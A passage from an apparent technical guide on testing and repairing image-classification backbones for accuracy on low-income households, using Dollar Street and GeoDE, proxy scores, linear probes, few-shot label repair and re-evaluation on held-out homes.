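If the two averages are 0.3 and 0.9, the score is 0.67. Computing it takes about 12 seconds per model and needs no Dollar Street photographs. Across 27 models, the ranking by this score had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the ranking by Dollar Street accuracy, and 0.80 after controlling for ImageNet accuracy. The score predicts only average Dollar Street accuracy. For models with a text network, zero-shot tests can serve as the quick screen, because *DataComp* found that they rank models almost exactly as linear probes do.

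2. **Measure.** Freeze each backbone, train the same kind of probe on the same images, and score every backbone on the same homes. Compare the hit rates for low-income homes first and the gaps second, with intervals from resampling homes. Keep GeoDE as a second test.

3. **Diagnose.** Remove photographs with disputed labels and correct poor class matches, such as "roof" with "tile roof". Then train a probe on local labels and test it on other homes. If the hit rate for low-income homes rises sharply, the last layer is worth retraining. If it hardly moves for any backbone on the shortlist, even with more labels, choose the backbone with the highest low-income hit rate and publish results by group.

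4. **Repair.** Start with about ten photographs per class, from as many different homes as possible, and balance them across regions and incomes. Double the number until the low-income hit rate stops rising. Borrow photographs from similar countries where local ones are missing. After each round, check every region, the classes that received no new labels, and GeoDE.

5. **Measure again on unseen households.** The homes used in the earlier steps now give flattering results, because the developer chose the backbone and the labels that did best on them. If five backbones are equally good and chance moves each score by about one point, the one that looks best will seem about 1.2 points better than it is. Holding back 20 of Dollar Street's 62 low-income homes would avoid this, but if hit rates vary between homes by a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would be about ± 6.6 points. New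 homes are better. Sixty low-income homes with 50 photographs each would cost about $3,200 at GeoDE's price, plus the cost of finding the families and recording their incomes. Keep the repair if the low-income hit rate rises by more than the interval for the difference and no other group falls by more than its own. Otherwise, go back to the original last layer and publish its results by group.
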